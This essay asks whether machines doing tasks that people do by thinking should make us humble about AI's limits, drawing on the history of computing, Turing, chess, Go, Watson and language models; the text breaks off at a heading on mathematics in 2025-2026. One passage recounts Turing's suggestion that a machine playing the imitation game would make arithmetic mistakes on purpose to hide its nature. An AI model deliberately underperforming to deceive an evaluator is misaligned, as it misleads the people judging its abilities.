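# Do tasks that people do by thinking show what AI systems can achieve?

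## The question and the terms needed to judge it

To multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, a person works out a hundred single-digit products, keeps track of the carries and adds up ten rows of figures. This takes minutes, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. Computers have been able to give the right answer almost instantly for eighty years. ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US War Department (1946) announced, needed 1/360 of a second to multiply by a ten-digit number.

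Even people who practice mental arithmetic remain far slower than computers. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers* lists Aaryan Shukla as the record holder. In December 2024 he calculated ten such products in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds, or about 15.5 seconds each. ENIAC multiplied longer numbers more than five thousand times faster. Experts also make mistakes. In one event in World Mental Calculation's *Memoriad 2024*, the results of a mental arithmetic contest, the fastest competitor finished in 115.26 seconds but made a minor error, and the gold medal went to someone who took 122.36 seconds.

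ENIAC's speed at multiplication showed quite a lot about what else it could do, within limits. Its first problem would have taken trained human calculators 100 years of labour. The machine and its operators finished in two weeks, with only two hours spent on electronic computing. Time magazine wrote that ENIAC did "nothing mysterious", since even the most complicated mathematical problem breaks down into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The same speed was therefore useful for shell trajectories, nuclear physics and weather forecasting. But a person had to break the problem down, and the machine's sponsors said that it "cannot do creative thinking". According to the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), a scientist had to write the equations and then turn them into a sequence of elementary operations before anyone set the machine's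 switches.

They were right about ENIAC, but their claim would have been a poor forecast about computers in general, because in November 2026 an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that many mathematicians regarded as the most important open problem in their field. However, nobody could have inferred from ENIAC's multiplication that a computer would later produce that proof.

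People tend to keep the word "thinking" for work they do slowly or badly, such as long calculation, chess, proof and planning. Machines now do much of that work faster or better, and some people conclude that everyone should be humble about what machines can achieve. Whether that conclusion holds depends on the task, why people find it hard, and how the machine came to do it.

### What counts as a thinking task

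A thinking task is one that people do by deliberate, effortful, step-by-step mental work. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from a 2011 book, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the multiplication 17 × 24 "a prototype of slow thinking". The solver recalls a procedure from school and carries it out in order while holding the intermediate results in memory. The solver's pupils widen with the effort until the solver finds the answer, 408, or gives up. Kahneman contrasts this with looking at a photograph of an angry woman, whose anger people recognise without having to work it out. Seeing, recognising a face and walking across a room also mostly happen without deliberate effort.

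Whether a task requires thinking can depend on who does it. Kahneman counts finding a strong chess move as an automatic activity for a chess master, so the same position can be a thinking task for a beginner and close to recognition for an expert. Effort alone does not make something a thinking task either. Parking in a narrow space and walking faster than one's natural pace both take attention, but they mainly involve perception and movement.

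The definition also describes how *people* do the task. It doesn't specify how a machine does it or whether the task is hard for a machine. Roboticists noticed long ago that seeing and moving were harder for computers than reasoning, an observation known as Moravec's paradox.

### The AI effect

People have also changed their minds about which tasks count as thinking. In 1833 Charles Babbage showed guests a working piece of his Difference Engine, a hand-cranked calculator. Ada Lovelace's mother saw it square and cube numbers and extract a root, and called it a "thinking machine", according to Wolfram's *Untangling the Tale of Ada Lovelace*. But in 1946 officials said that a far better calculator did no original thinking.

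This habit of withdrawing the label once a machine does the task is called the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, thought that the central issue was the "social, not scientific" definition of thinking. In her book *Machines Who Think*, she observed that once AI researchers solve a problem, people stop taking it as evidence of intelligence, so the field seems to consist only of its failures. The computer scientist Larry Tesler, in *CV*, gives his own version, from about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". People usually misquote it as a remark about *artificial* intelligence, but Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence and must therefore find another name for whatever a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do.

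The proof of the Riemann hypothesis brought both reactions within days. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, took it as the moment when AI overtook people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want a new ideal of proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and they deny that the AI proofs have met it. A few months earlier, Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, had turned the AI effect into something like a rule for giving credit, under which anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. People would still get credit for work such as choosing the problem or finding the decisive reformulation, at least until the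 tools can do that too.

These proposals are reasonable. De Toffoli and Duede ask what mathematicians want proofs for, and Guo asks who deserves credit. Neither question bears on whether a machine can settle a hard conjecture, so taking the label away from a task is no evidence of a limit on machines. People who point out the AI effect tend to forget that showing someone has changed how they use a word also doesn't show whether a machine can do the next task.

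### Two readings of "slowly or poorly"

If people call work "thinking" when it is done slowly or poorly, it matters who does it poorly, because the two possible answers support different arguments.

One reading is that people do such tasks badly, which may leave machines room to do better. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* uses multiplication as an example. The processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. The task takes only a few million very simple operations, and people happen to perform far below what is possible. But room for improvement doesn't show how to build a machine that does better. People are bad at predicting stock prices and picking hit songs, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay sceptical of rules of thumb about AI, lists both among the tasks that are also hard for machines.

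On the other reading, the machine does the task badly at first, and its bad first attempt is an early sign of what it will later do well. Multiplication can test this reading too, because the language models behind today's chatbots are not calculators. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a very small transformer, a model of the same general design, to multiply two four-digit numbers. When they trained it on questions and answers alone, it got fewer than 1% right. A larger version, with twelve layers instead of two, did no better. The small model got 100% right when they instead trained it on examples that included the written working, and deleted a little more of the working each round until only the question and answer remained.

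The way the first model failed is instructive. Number the digits of the answer from the right, starting at zero. Digit *k* is

c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10,

where s_k is the sum of all products a_i·b_j of one digit from each number with i + j = k, and r_{k−1} is the carry from the previous column. A digit near the middle therefore depends on many products at once: c_3 needs four in its own column and six more through the carry. The model quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and after a while it learned c_2. It never learned the four in between. Anyone watching the early results would have seen half the digits fall into place and might well have expected the rest to follow. They did not follow until the researchers changed the training, either with the vanishing worked steps or with an added exercise in which the model had to predict the running sum.

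A task on which AI systems start badly, then, may be a dead end, or it may be one change of method away from being solved. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* correctly notes that scores on many benchmarks shot from near 0 to near 100 in a short time. But an observer can't tell from a low early score alone which kind of task it is.

### How developers make and test a current AI system

The multiplication experiment is a small-scale version of how developers build large systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of general-purpose AI published in February, describes the process in more detail. A model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and numbers called weights set the strengths of the connections between them. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, often with images and audio as well. For text, the model usually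 has to predict the next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the prediction is off. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a model that has broad knowledge but is not tailored to any particular task.

Post-training then shapes the model. Developers may show it examples of good work in some field, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Sometimes the good answers are those that people prefer. In mathematics and programming, software can often check answers by comparing them with a known result or by running the code. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it lets a model train on far more problems than people could mark.

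Many recent systems also reason at length before they answer, writing out intermediate steps called a "chain of thought". This uses more computation each time the system runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until somebody grinds it and stays dry until somebody drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and gave a justification. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and found that coffee beans fitted best. Since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and this extra computation, and less from model size.

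The finished product usually combines the model with tools, such as web search or a way to run programs. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be passing the calculation to a tool. That makes no difference to a customer, but it matters when judging what the model itself has learned.

Developers and outside researchers mostly test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules. Benchmarks make systems comparable, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is because real work is messier than the test. The report also calls current abilities "jagged", meaning that one system can excel on very hard problems and fail on some basic ones.

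### Terms for comparing people and machines

The human range is the span of performance on a task from a beginner to the best person alive. In mental multiplication of eight-digit numbers, some people at the low end would give up, while Shukla, at the high end, took fifteen seconds. It is useful to specify which end of the range a machine has passed. A typical adult is a poor standard for a specialist exam. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* proposes a stricter standard, under which a system is superhuman at an exam only if no person on earth could beat it even after careful preparation.

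A task's ceiling is the best performance that the problem and the available information allow any solver to reach. In multiplication, the ceiling for accuracy is a correct answer, which a patient person can reach with paper. A machine cannot be more accurate than that, though it can be faster and more reliable than the person.

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, which researchers measure by time taken, failure rate or a rating. Machine difficulty is how hard it is for a given AI system, measured by failure rate or by the computation the system uses. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares the two. The experimenters gave people and models the same puzzles about finding the best explanation, and compared people's response times with the number of tokens (fragments of text) in each model's reasoning. Longer puzzles take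 longer to read, so they first removed the effect of length. For one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, the remaining correlation was highly significant. De Varda and colleagues had earlier reported a similar result on seven tasks. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that this earlier result shows people and models slowing down on the same items, but not that they do so for the same reason.

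How hard a task is for a machine also depends on how people present it. Bai and colleagues attribute models' trouble with multiplication to the need to combine digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this on the grounds that the method children learn at school needs only two digits and a carry at each step. On that view, the distance comes from how researchers lay out the problem for the model, and a different layout could remove it.

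A verifier is anything that can check an answer quickly and reliably. A test suite checks a program, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks a mathematical argument in which every inference is explicit. Legal argument has no comparable verifier, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that this lack may hold machines back in law more than any special difficulty of the subject.

Transfer means that success on one kind of task carries over to another kind that the system did not train for. Success on harder tasks of the same kind is different, and a system can fail even at those. For example, standard transformers that learn to multiply numbers of one length get almost every answer wrong on longer numbers.

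### An order of judgement

Suppose that a model has begun to produce correct proofs, and somebody says that it will soon be able to run a research laboratory. The first step in judging this claim is to establish which system will do what, with which tools, and as well as whom. It also matters whether the claim is that the model will do this or only that nobody has shown it can't, because the second is much easier to defend. The next step is to check how earlier forecasts of this form turned out, since some of their dates have passed. The third is to ask why people struggle with proofs. A machine has more room to outperform people if the cause is their short memory than if the task itself limits how well anyone can do it. It makes sense to compare difficulties only after these steps, by asking whether the problems that mathematicians can't solve are the same ones that the model can't solve.

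The next step is to compare the training available for each task. Proofs have a verifier and a large written literature, while a laboratory gives slow, ambiguous feedback, and much of what its director knows is not written down. The last two steps are tests. One is to give the model harder proofs than it has already managed and measure how quickly its success rate falls. The other is to give it some of the laboratory's actual work, such as choosing which experiment to drop when money runs short.

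## The argument from thinking tasks to humility about machines

People usually argue for humility by remarking that machines now do things that people had to think hard about, so nobody should be sure what machines can't do. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People do X by thinking.
2. A machine does X faster or better than people do.
3. Whatever let the machine do X may let it do more.
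4. So people should be humble about the limits of machines.

Humility about machines can mean two things. The modest conclusion is that nobody should claim machines have a limit without giving a reason, or for a reason that would also have ruled out what they already do. The strong conclusion is that machines that do some thinking tasks will do the rest too. It is easy to argue for the modest conclusion and then write as if the strong one had been shown.

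The modest conclusion needs little more than the first two premises. People have to think to multiply ten-digit numbers, yet ENIAC did it in the 1940s. So the fact that people have to think to draft a contract doesn't show that a machine will never draft a good one. Premise 3 hardly matters here, because "may" in the conclusion only means that the question is open.

Somebody might argue more narrowly that models will draft poor contracts because contracts have no verifier. ENIAC's ability to multiply doesn't count against this argument. It may be wrong, but showing that takes evidence about contracts.

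The strong conclusion changes "may" to "will", which requires the extra premise that the remaining thinking tasks depend on the same thing that let the machine do X. ENIAC's speed let it calculate shell trajectories, which break down into arithmetic, but didn't let it write the equations, which was also a thinking task. Anyone who holds the strong conclusion therefore has to explain what let the machine do X and show that the other tasks need nothing else, not just that they all feel like thinking to people. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) calls "think" a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that people pack many meanings into.

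### Turing's version

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) separated a modest claim about possible computers from a bolder forecast. He thought "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. His main question was whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well", rather than whether the computers of 1950 would. He also believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes. He saw no harm in publishing conjectures as long as the writer made clear that they were conjectures.

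Turing also had a firmer basis for premise 3 than most people who use the argument today. A digital computer with enough storage and speed, and the right program, can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, so nobody has to build a new machine for each new kind of process. But this only shows what a computer could do with the right program, which somebody or something still has to find.

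Turing answered an objection he called "heads in the sand", which holds that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He thought consolation was a more fitting reply than refutation. He also suspected that intellectual people felt the objection most strongly, since they value thinking more than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He was right that an outcome isn't unlikely just because it would be dreadful. But someone who would hate to see machines do mathematics may still have a good reason to think that they can't.

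Turing's explanation of why people claim that machines will "never" do something is more useful. People had told him that no machine would ever have a sense of humour, learn from experience, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream or do anything really new. They usually offered no support. Turing attributed their confidence to induction. A person sees thousands of machines, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing compared this to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

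Induction is also how people make most of their good predictions, so tracing a belief to induction does little to discredit it. But Turing also traced many of the machines' limits to their small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare, so the failures of those early machines were weak evidence about machines with a million times the memory.

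Turing responded similarly to Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". He agreed with Douglas Hartree, a fellow computing pioneer, that her evidence gave her no reason to believe the engine could originate anything, which doesn't show that it couldn't.

Some limits do meet the standard of the modest conclusion. Turing proved that any digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, will give a wrong answer or no answer to some yes-or-no questions about the behaviour of machines. That proof gave no reason to expect that computers couldn't multiply or play chess. People who use it to argue for human superiority must also show that human minds don't have such limits, and Turing pointed out that nobody had proved this.

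### "It does not really think"

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". The philosopher John Searle gave the objection its best-known form in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book. The person receives questions in Chinese, matches symbols according to the rules, and sends out answers that read like a native speaker's. Because the person understands neither the questions nor the answers, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

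Turing had replied to Jefferson that, taken to the extreme, this view makes it impossible to know that anyone else thinks either. People get round the problem with a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and examiners already question students aloud to find out whether they understand a subject or have learnt it by rote. The reply is decent but incomplete, since a follower of Searle can answer that other people, unlike a program, have brains like one's own.

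Nobody has to settle this dispute to judge the argument for humility. Searle assumes that the room gives the right answers and argues that it does so without understanding, so his story can't be a reason to expect the performance to fail.

In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson separates the question of whether AI will match people at every task from the question of whether it will ever "truly think". Someone could consistently answer yes to either one and no to the other. When a reader of his blog wrote that GPT only seems to interpret and learn, Aaronson replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilisation. He coined the name "Justaism" for treating the two questions as one, as in "justa next-token predictor" or "justa stochastic parrot".

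The joke is fair, but the same talk contains a better argument. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, struggled with primary-school mathematics. Aaronson estimated that GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate mathematics and science courses that had no laboratory work. "Next-token predictor" describes both models equally well, so the phrase can't explain what either model couldn't do. A critic who wants to infer a limit from the phrase must also say what predicting tokens prevents a model from doing, which is a claim about method.

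### Performance and competence

A critic can accept that a machine did a task and still doubt that this reveals much, because the machine may have used a method that works only for that task. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, its underlying knowledge or ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction. For example, a native English speaker who gets lost in a long sentence full of nested clauses knows the grammar but has run out of working memory.

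Brooks (2017) distinguishes performance from competence to warn against overestimating machines. By competence he means ability across a range of related tasks. If a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, it makes sense to ask the same person how to pay on the bus, because a person who knows one of these things usually knows the other. In 2017, image-labelling systems could correctly caption a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who wrote that caption could also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old could play, but the labelling systems could not answer questions at all. Brooks makes a similar point about the programs that beat the world's best players at chess and Go. A good human player can cope with a small change in the rules, but those programs could not.

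The Frisbee example is dated, because current chatbots that accept images can answer such questions, but the inference that Brooks attacked is still wrong. Developers built these chatbots separately from the captioning programs and trained them on enormous amounts of text and images. Somebody who saw the caption in 2017 and concluded that the program knew about Frisbees was wrong about that program, even though other systems could answer the questions a few years later.

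Brooks's warning applies to newer systems in another form. Of the errors Brooks identified, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) considers four especially relevant to the excitement about today's AI, and he lists this one first. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes two ways a model can score well on a test without having the ability people infer from the score. The test questions may have been in its training data, or the model may piece together answers from similar questions, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. If either happened, the machine could do X because it had seen X or something close to it, and there is little reason to expect it to do more.

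So a strange method is no objection to the modest conclusion. If a machine reaches the right answer by any method, anyone who said that no machine could was wrong. But the strong conclusion depends entirely on which method the machine used.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction in the other direction, to failures. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface. Firestone takes this as evidence that they know about falling and lack only the motor control to show it. Other failures reflect a real lack of ability. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so one project raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with human parents and taught him sign language. He learned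 some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone wants similar "species-fair" comparisons for machines, with irrelevant obstacles removed before anyone draws a conclusion.

### When the human way becomes the standard

A machine can lose Turing's imitation game by being too good at arithmetic. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing explains later that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away. He admitted that machines might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do, and he called this objection "a very strong one". He answered that it would not matter if a machine passed anyway. Passing the game is therefore reasonable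 evidence that a machine has an ability, but failing it is poor evidence that the machine lacks one.

Firestone describes a case in which researchers marked machines down for something unrelated to the ability in question. Image classifiers such as AlexNet confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects. They labelled one pattern, a set of grey and white bars on a swirling background, "crossword puzzle". Critics took such errors as a sign that machines see nothing like people do, because no person would call that picture a crossword. But the classifier couldn't answer "some bars on a swirl", because it had to choose from a fixed list of labels that included "school bus", "bagel" and "starfish". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same pictures and a short list of labels, people picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict. At least part of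 the difference between people and machines came from limiting the machine to those labels.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent example using a false-belief test, which checks whether somebody can keep track of what another person wrongly believes. A model without post-training may fail because it cannot reply in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings may show that it tracks the belief. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for an examiner's failure to notice that a side demand of the test held the model back. They also identify a second bias, the habit of dismissing a model's way of solving a problem because people solve it differently.

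The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, focuses on how people flatter themselves through what he calls "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) identifies grammar tests as a likely place for this bias, because a researcher may demand nearly perfect scores from a model but excuse a person's mistakes as slips. Buckner also describes a form of the AI effect, in which critics add "real" or "genuine" to the name of an ability each time a machine meets the old definition.

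Buckner's best example is about how much practice people and machines need. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Critics conclude that machines learn far less efficiently. Buckner answers that people undercount human practice. If human vision takes in ten to twelve images a second, a baby gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of a new toy in ten minutes, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. He therefore counts tens of thousands of examples where we would ordinarily count one. The correction is good but rough, because successive glimpses of the same toy are nearly identical, and Buckner concedes that it is hard to decide what should count. It weakens the critics' comparison but doesn't show that people and machines learn equally fast.

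Machines sometimes fail even when the test is fair. Firestone also discusses an experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on simple puzzles about shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but all nine scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. People and networks had the same two possible answers, and the experimenters had ruled out sharpness of vision as an explanation. Firestone accepts this as a real difference. But the experiment tested only one family of networks, and inferring a limit on all machines from it would be the induction that Turing complained about.

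### What "superhuman" leaves out

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio interrupted, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine couldn't perform any computation that a brain does.

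Bengio's website defined superhuman AI as a system that outperforms humans "on a vast array of tasks", and Vallor asks what counts as a task. Playing with a child is intelligent behaviour, but it is a mistake to treat it as a search for the most efficient solution. A cheetah outruns people, but they don't call it superhuman. If outperforming people at one task were enough, superhuman machines would have existed since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke codes faster than people could.

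Vallor is right about the word "superhuman". With no task attached, it invites people to assume that a machine that is faster than people also has their other abilities. The remedy is to say what the machine is superhuman at, and by what measure. But Vallor's claim that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system rests largely on consciousness and feeling, and what today's systems lack does not show which thinking tasks later ones will be unable to do. Bengio's question supports only the modest conclusion that if the brain is a machine, then some machine can do what a brain does. Whether anybody will build one, when, and by which method remain open questions. Vallor came away thinking that the two of them had disagreed only about what human beings are, and never about machine learning.

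### Confident forecasts of success

Our ignorance makes it rash to promise success as well as to declare a limit. Brooks asks readers to imagine handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. It glows, plays music, does sums and shows him a copy of his own *Principia*. Newton would have no idea how it worked, so he couldn't tell what its limits were. He might not guess that it could reach somebody on the other side of the world. He might also expect it to run forever without recharging, or wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks complains that people argue about future AI in this way. They tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, a claim nobody can refute because nobody has said how the AI would work.

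Optimists should therefore be modest too, and not predict that machines will do something on grounds that would also have predicted successes that never came. One such ground is that a quantity has doubled every year so far. Brooks once showed sponsors that the storage in a $400 iPod had doubled each year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256. Growth had stopped once the device could hold any reasonable person's music collection. Critics of AI describe a related mistake, the first-step fallacy, in which people assume that an early success is the first step on a continuous path to the goal.

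Brooks's own essay shows why sceptics need the same discipline. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and he took this as a sign that AI systems were a long way from improving their own code. AI systems surpassed that student years ago. Aaronson was more careful when he described GPT-5's help with a proof in quantum complexity theory: "Right now, it almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison 2025). "Right now" limits the claim to one model in September 2025, so it stays true however good the next model is.

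### What would count against each conclusion

The modest conclusion is a rule about which reasons to accept, not a forecast, so no single failure by a machine can refute it. A pattern of failures could count against it, though. Suppose people had listed many tasks in advance and marked some as impossible for machines simply because they take thought, judgement or creativity. If machines had then learned to do the unmarked tasks but few of the marked ones, that reason would have been a good guide to what machines can do, and people following the rule would have ignored useful evidence.

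The strong conclusion is easier to test if its supporters say which tasks they mean and by when. Aaronson offers a restrained version. He expects AI of the current kind to match or beat the best human within "a matter of years" at any contest that has objective rules, was not designed to separate people from machines, and provides enough examples of play. He calls this falsifiable but admits that it contains weasel phrases. The most important is "a matter of years", because without a specific number a supporter can always ask for more time. If he set a date, a contest that met his conditions and that people still won on that date would count against his claim.

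For thinking tasks in general, the argument would be weakened most if systems kept improving at mathematics and programming while their results on some other thinking task stayed flat for a long time. Researchers would first have to rule out the way the task was tested as the cause, by changing the format, allowing the usual tools and giving people the same constraints. They would also need a way to score the task. Aaronson mentions a task proposed by the physicist Roger Penrose, *seeing* that the axioms of set theory are consistent. A machine can always say that it sees this, and Aaronson doesn't know how anyone would check.

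## How earlier forecasts from such tasks turned out

In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the talk in 1958. *What AI Still Can't Do*, the abstract of a 2021 talk, lists two more of Simon's ten-year predictions, that computers would compose music of considerable aesthetic value and that most theories in psychology would be computer programs.

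Simon and Newell based their confidence on the Logic Theorist, a program they had helped to write, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. It used rules of thumb to pick promising steps instead of trying every possible one, and they thought that people solved problems in much the same way. They therefore expected the range of problems that machines could handle to become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Their belief that one method lay behind both the program's success and the rest of human thinking supplied the premise missing from the strong conclusion.

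The chess prediction came true in May 1997, after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. When the theorem prediction came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for about sixty years, though few people outside the subject had heard of it. According to the 2021 abstract, Simon's other three predictions were still "nowhere near" coming true, but five years later this was no longer true of theorems.

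### Chess and general intelligence

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

Deep Blue could only play chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second on specialised chips and scored them with rules that its builders had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Hofstadter had already conceded to the *New York Times* in 1996, after Kasparov lost a single game to an earlier version of the machine, that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

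Simon and Hofstadter disagreed about the date, but both wrongly assumed that playing chess well requires the same abilities as other kinds of thinking. Simon inferred that a machine good at chess would soon be good at the rest, while Hofstadter inferred that a machine would not play chess well until it could do the rest. Neither considered that a method might work for chess and very little else.

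### Go and Watson

After Deep Blue's win, many people predicted that humans would keep beating computers at Go. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at the game. They were right that Deep Blue's kind of search would not work for Go, because a player has around 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess.

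It took twenty years for a program to beat the top-ranked Go player. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie, who was then ranked first, in May 2017. A version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the one that had played Ke Jie (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). DeepMind had trained neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves, rather than speeding up Deep Blue's search, so the program needed to look at far fewer positions. Hut was right about the limits of the old method, but a program won at Go sooner than he predicted.

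IBM, by contrast, expected too much of its Watson system. In February 2011 Watson beat the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon presented it as a future assistant to doctors. The company reasoned that a machine that could find answers in a mass of text should also be able to find them in medical journals and patients' records. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a version of Watson that would advise on cancer treatment, then dropped it without using it on patients. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business.

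A quiz clue has one short answer, and IBM's researchers had found that about 95% of *Jeopardy!* answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. A cancer patient's file, by contrast, contains abbreviations, gaps and contradictions, and experts may disagree about the right treatment. Today's chatbots answer many medical questions well, so the goal was reachable, but their developers used a different method that Watson's quiz victory did not suggest.

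### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 2012 paper *A History of First Step Fallacies* collects cases like Watson's, in which people mistook an early success for the start of a continuous path to the goal. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is closer to the moon, and a taller tree would get it closer still, but it can't get there by climbing trees.

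Dreyfus took the idea from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation in the 1950s. Bar-Hillel thought that going from not doing something at all to doing it badly is usually a much shorter step than going from there to doing it well, and that people misjudged the difference. Early translation programs produced rough versions of simple sentences within a few years, and sponsors assumed that good translations would soon follow.

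Bar-Hillel was right about those programs. But in 1960 he also said that no existing *or imaginable* program could work out that "pen" means an enclosure in "The box was in the pen", when the story is about a child looking for a toy box. That would require knowledge of how big pens and boxes are, and he thought the idea of giving a machine all such knowledge was absurd. Language models now routinely interpret the word correctly. Although Bar-Hillel had identified the fallacy, he did what the modest conclusion warns against. His reasoning was good for programs with hand-written dictionaries, but he applied it to every imaginable program.

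Calling a forecast a first-step fallacy therefore shows only that the optimist hasn't yet given an argument for it. Continued progress from the early success may still reach the goal. We can find out by asking what that success depended on and whether the goal needs anything more.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is mostly perception and movement rather than thinking. It is still relevant because people used early successes to forecast the future of automated driving, and because it shows how long AI systems can take to go from doing a task badly to doing it well.

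In 1987 a van that Ernst Dickmanns and his team had built in Munich drove itself along an empty motorway. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did 98% of the steering, while they worked the accelerator and brake. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years.

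On a generous reading, he was right. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, began giving rides to selected residents of Phoenix in 2017, with an employee behind the wheel. It launched a paid service there in December 2018 and began offering the general public rides with nobody in the driver's seat in October 2020, 33 years after the Munich van's motorway run. The cars then spread slowly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, cars that need no human driver within their service area provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024.

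A passenger can't sleep in a car that steers itself for only 98% of a trip across a continent, and the remaining 2% contains most of the difficulty. Part of the delay also had nothing to do with ability. Dan Mayland, the forecaster in that interview, compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to build cars and satisfy regulators city by city. He expected a share of 2.2% in 2027, while the median expert on the same panel expected 7.3%. Anyone who uses self-driving cars as evidence that AI progress is slow should specify whether they mean the delay in ability or the delay in deployment.

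### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026
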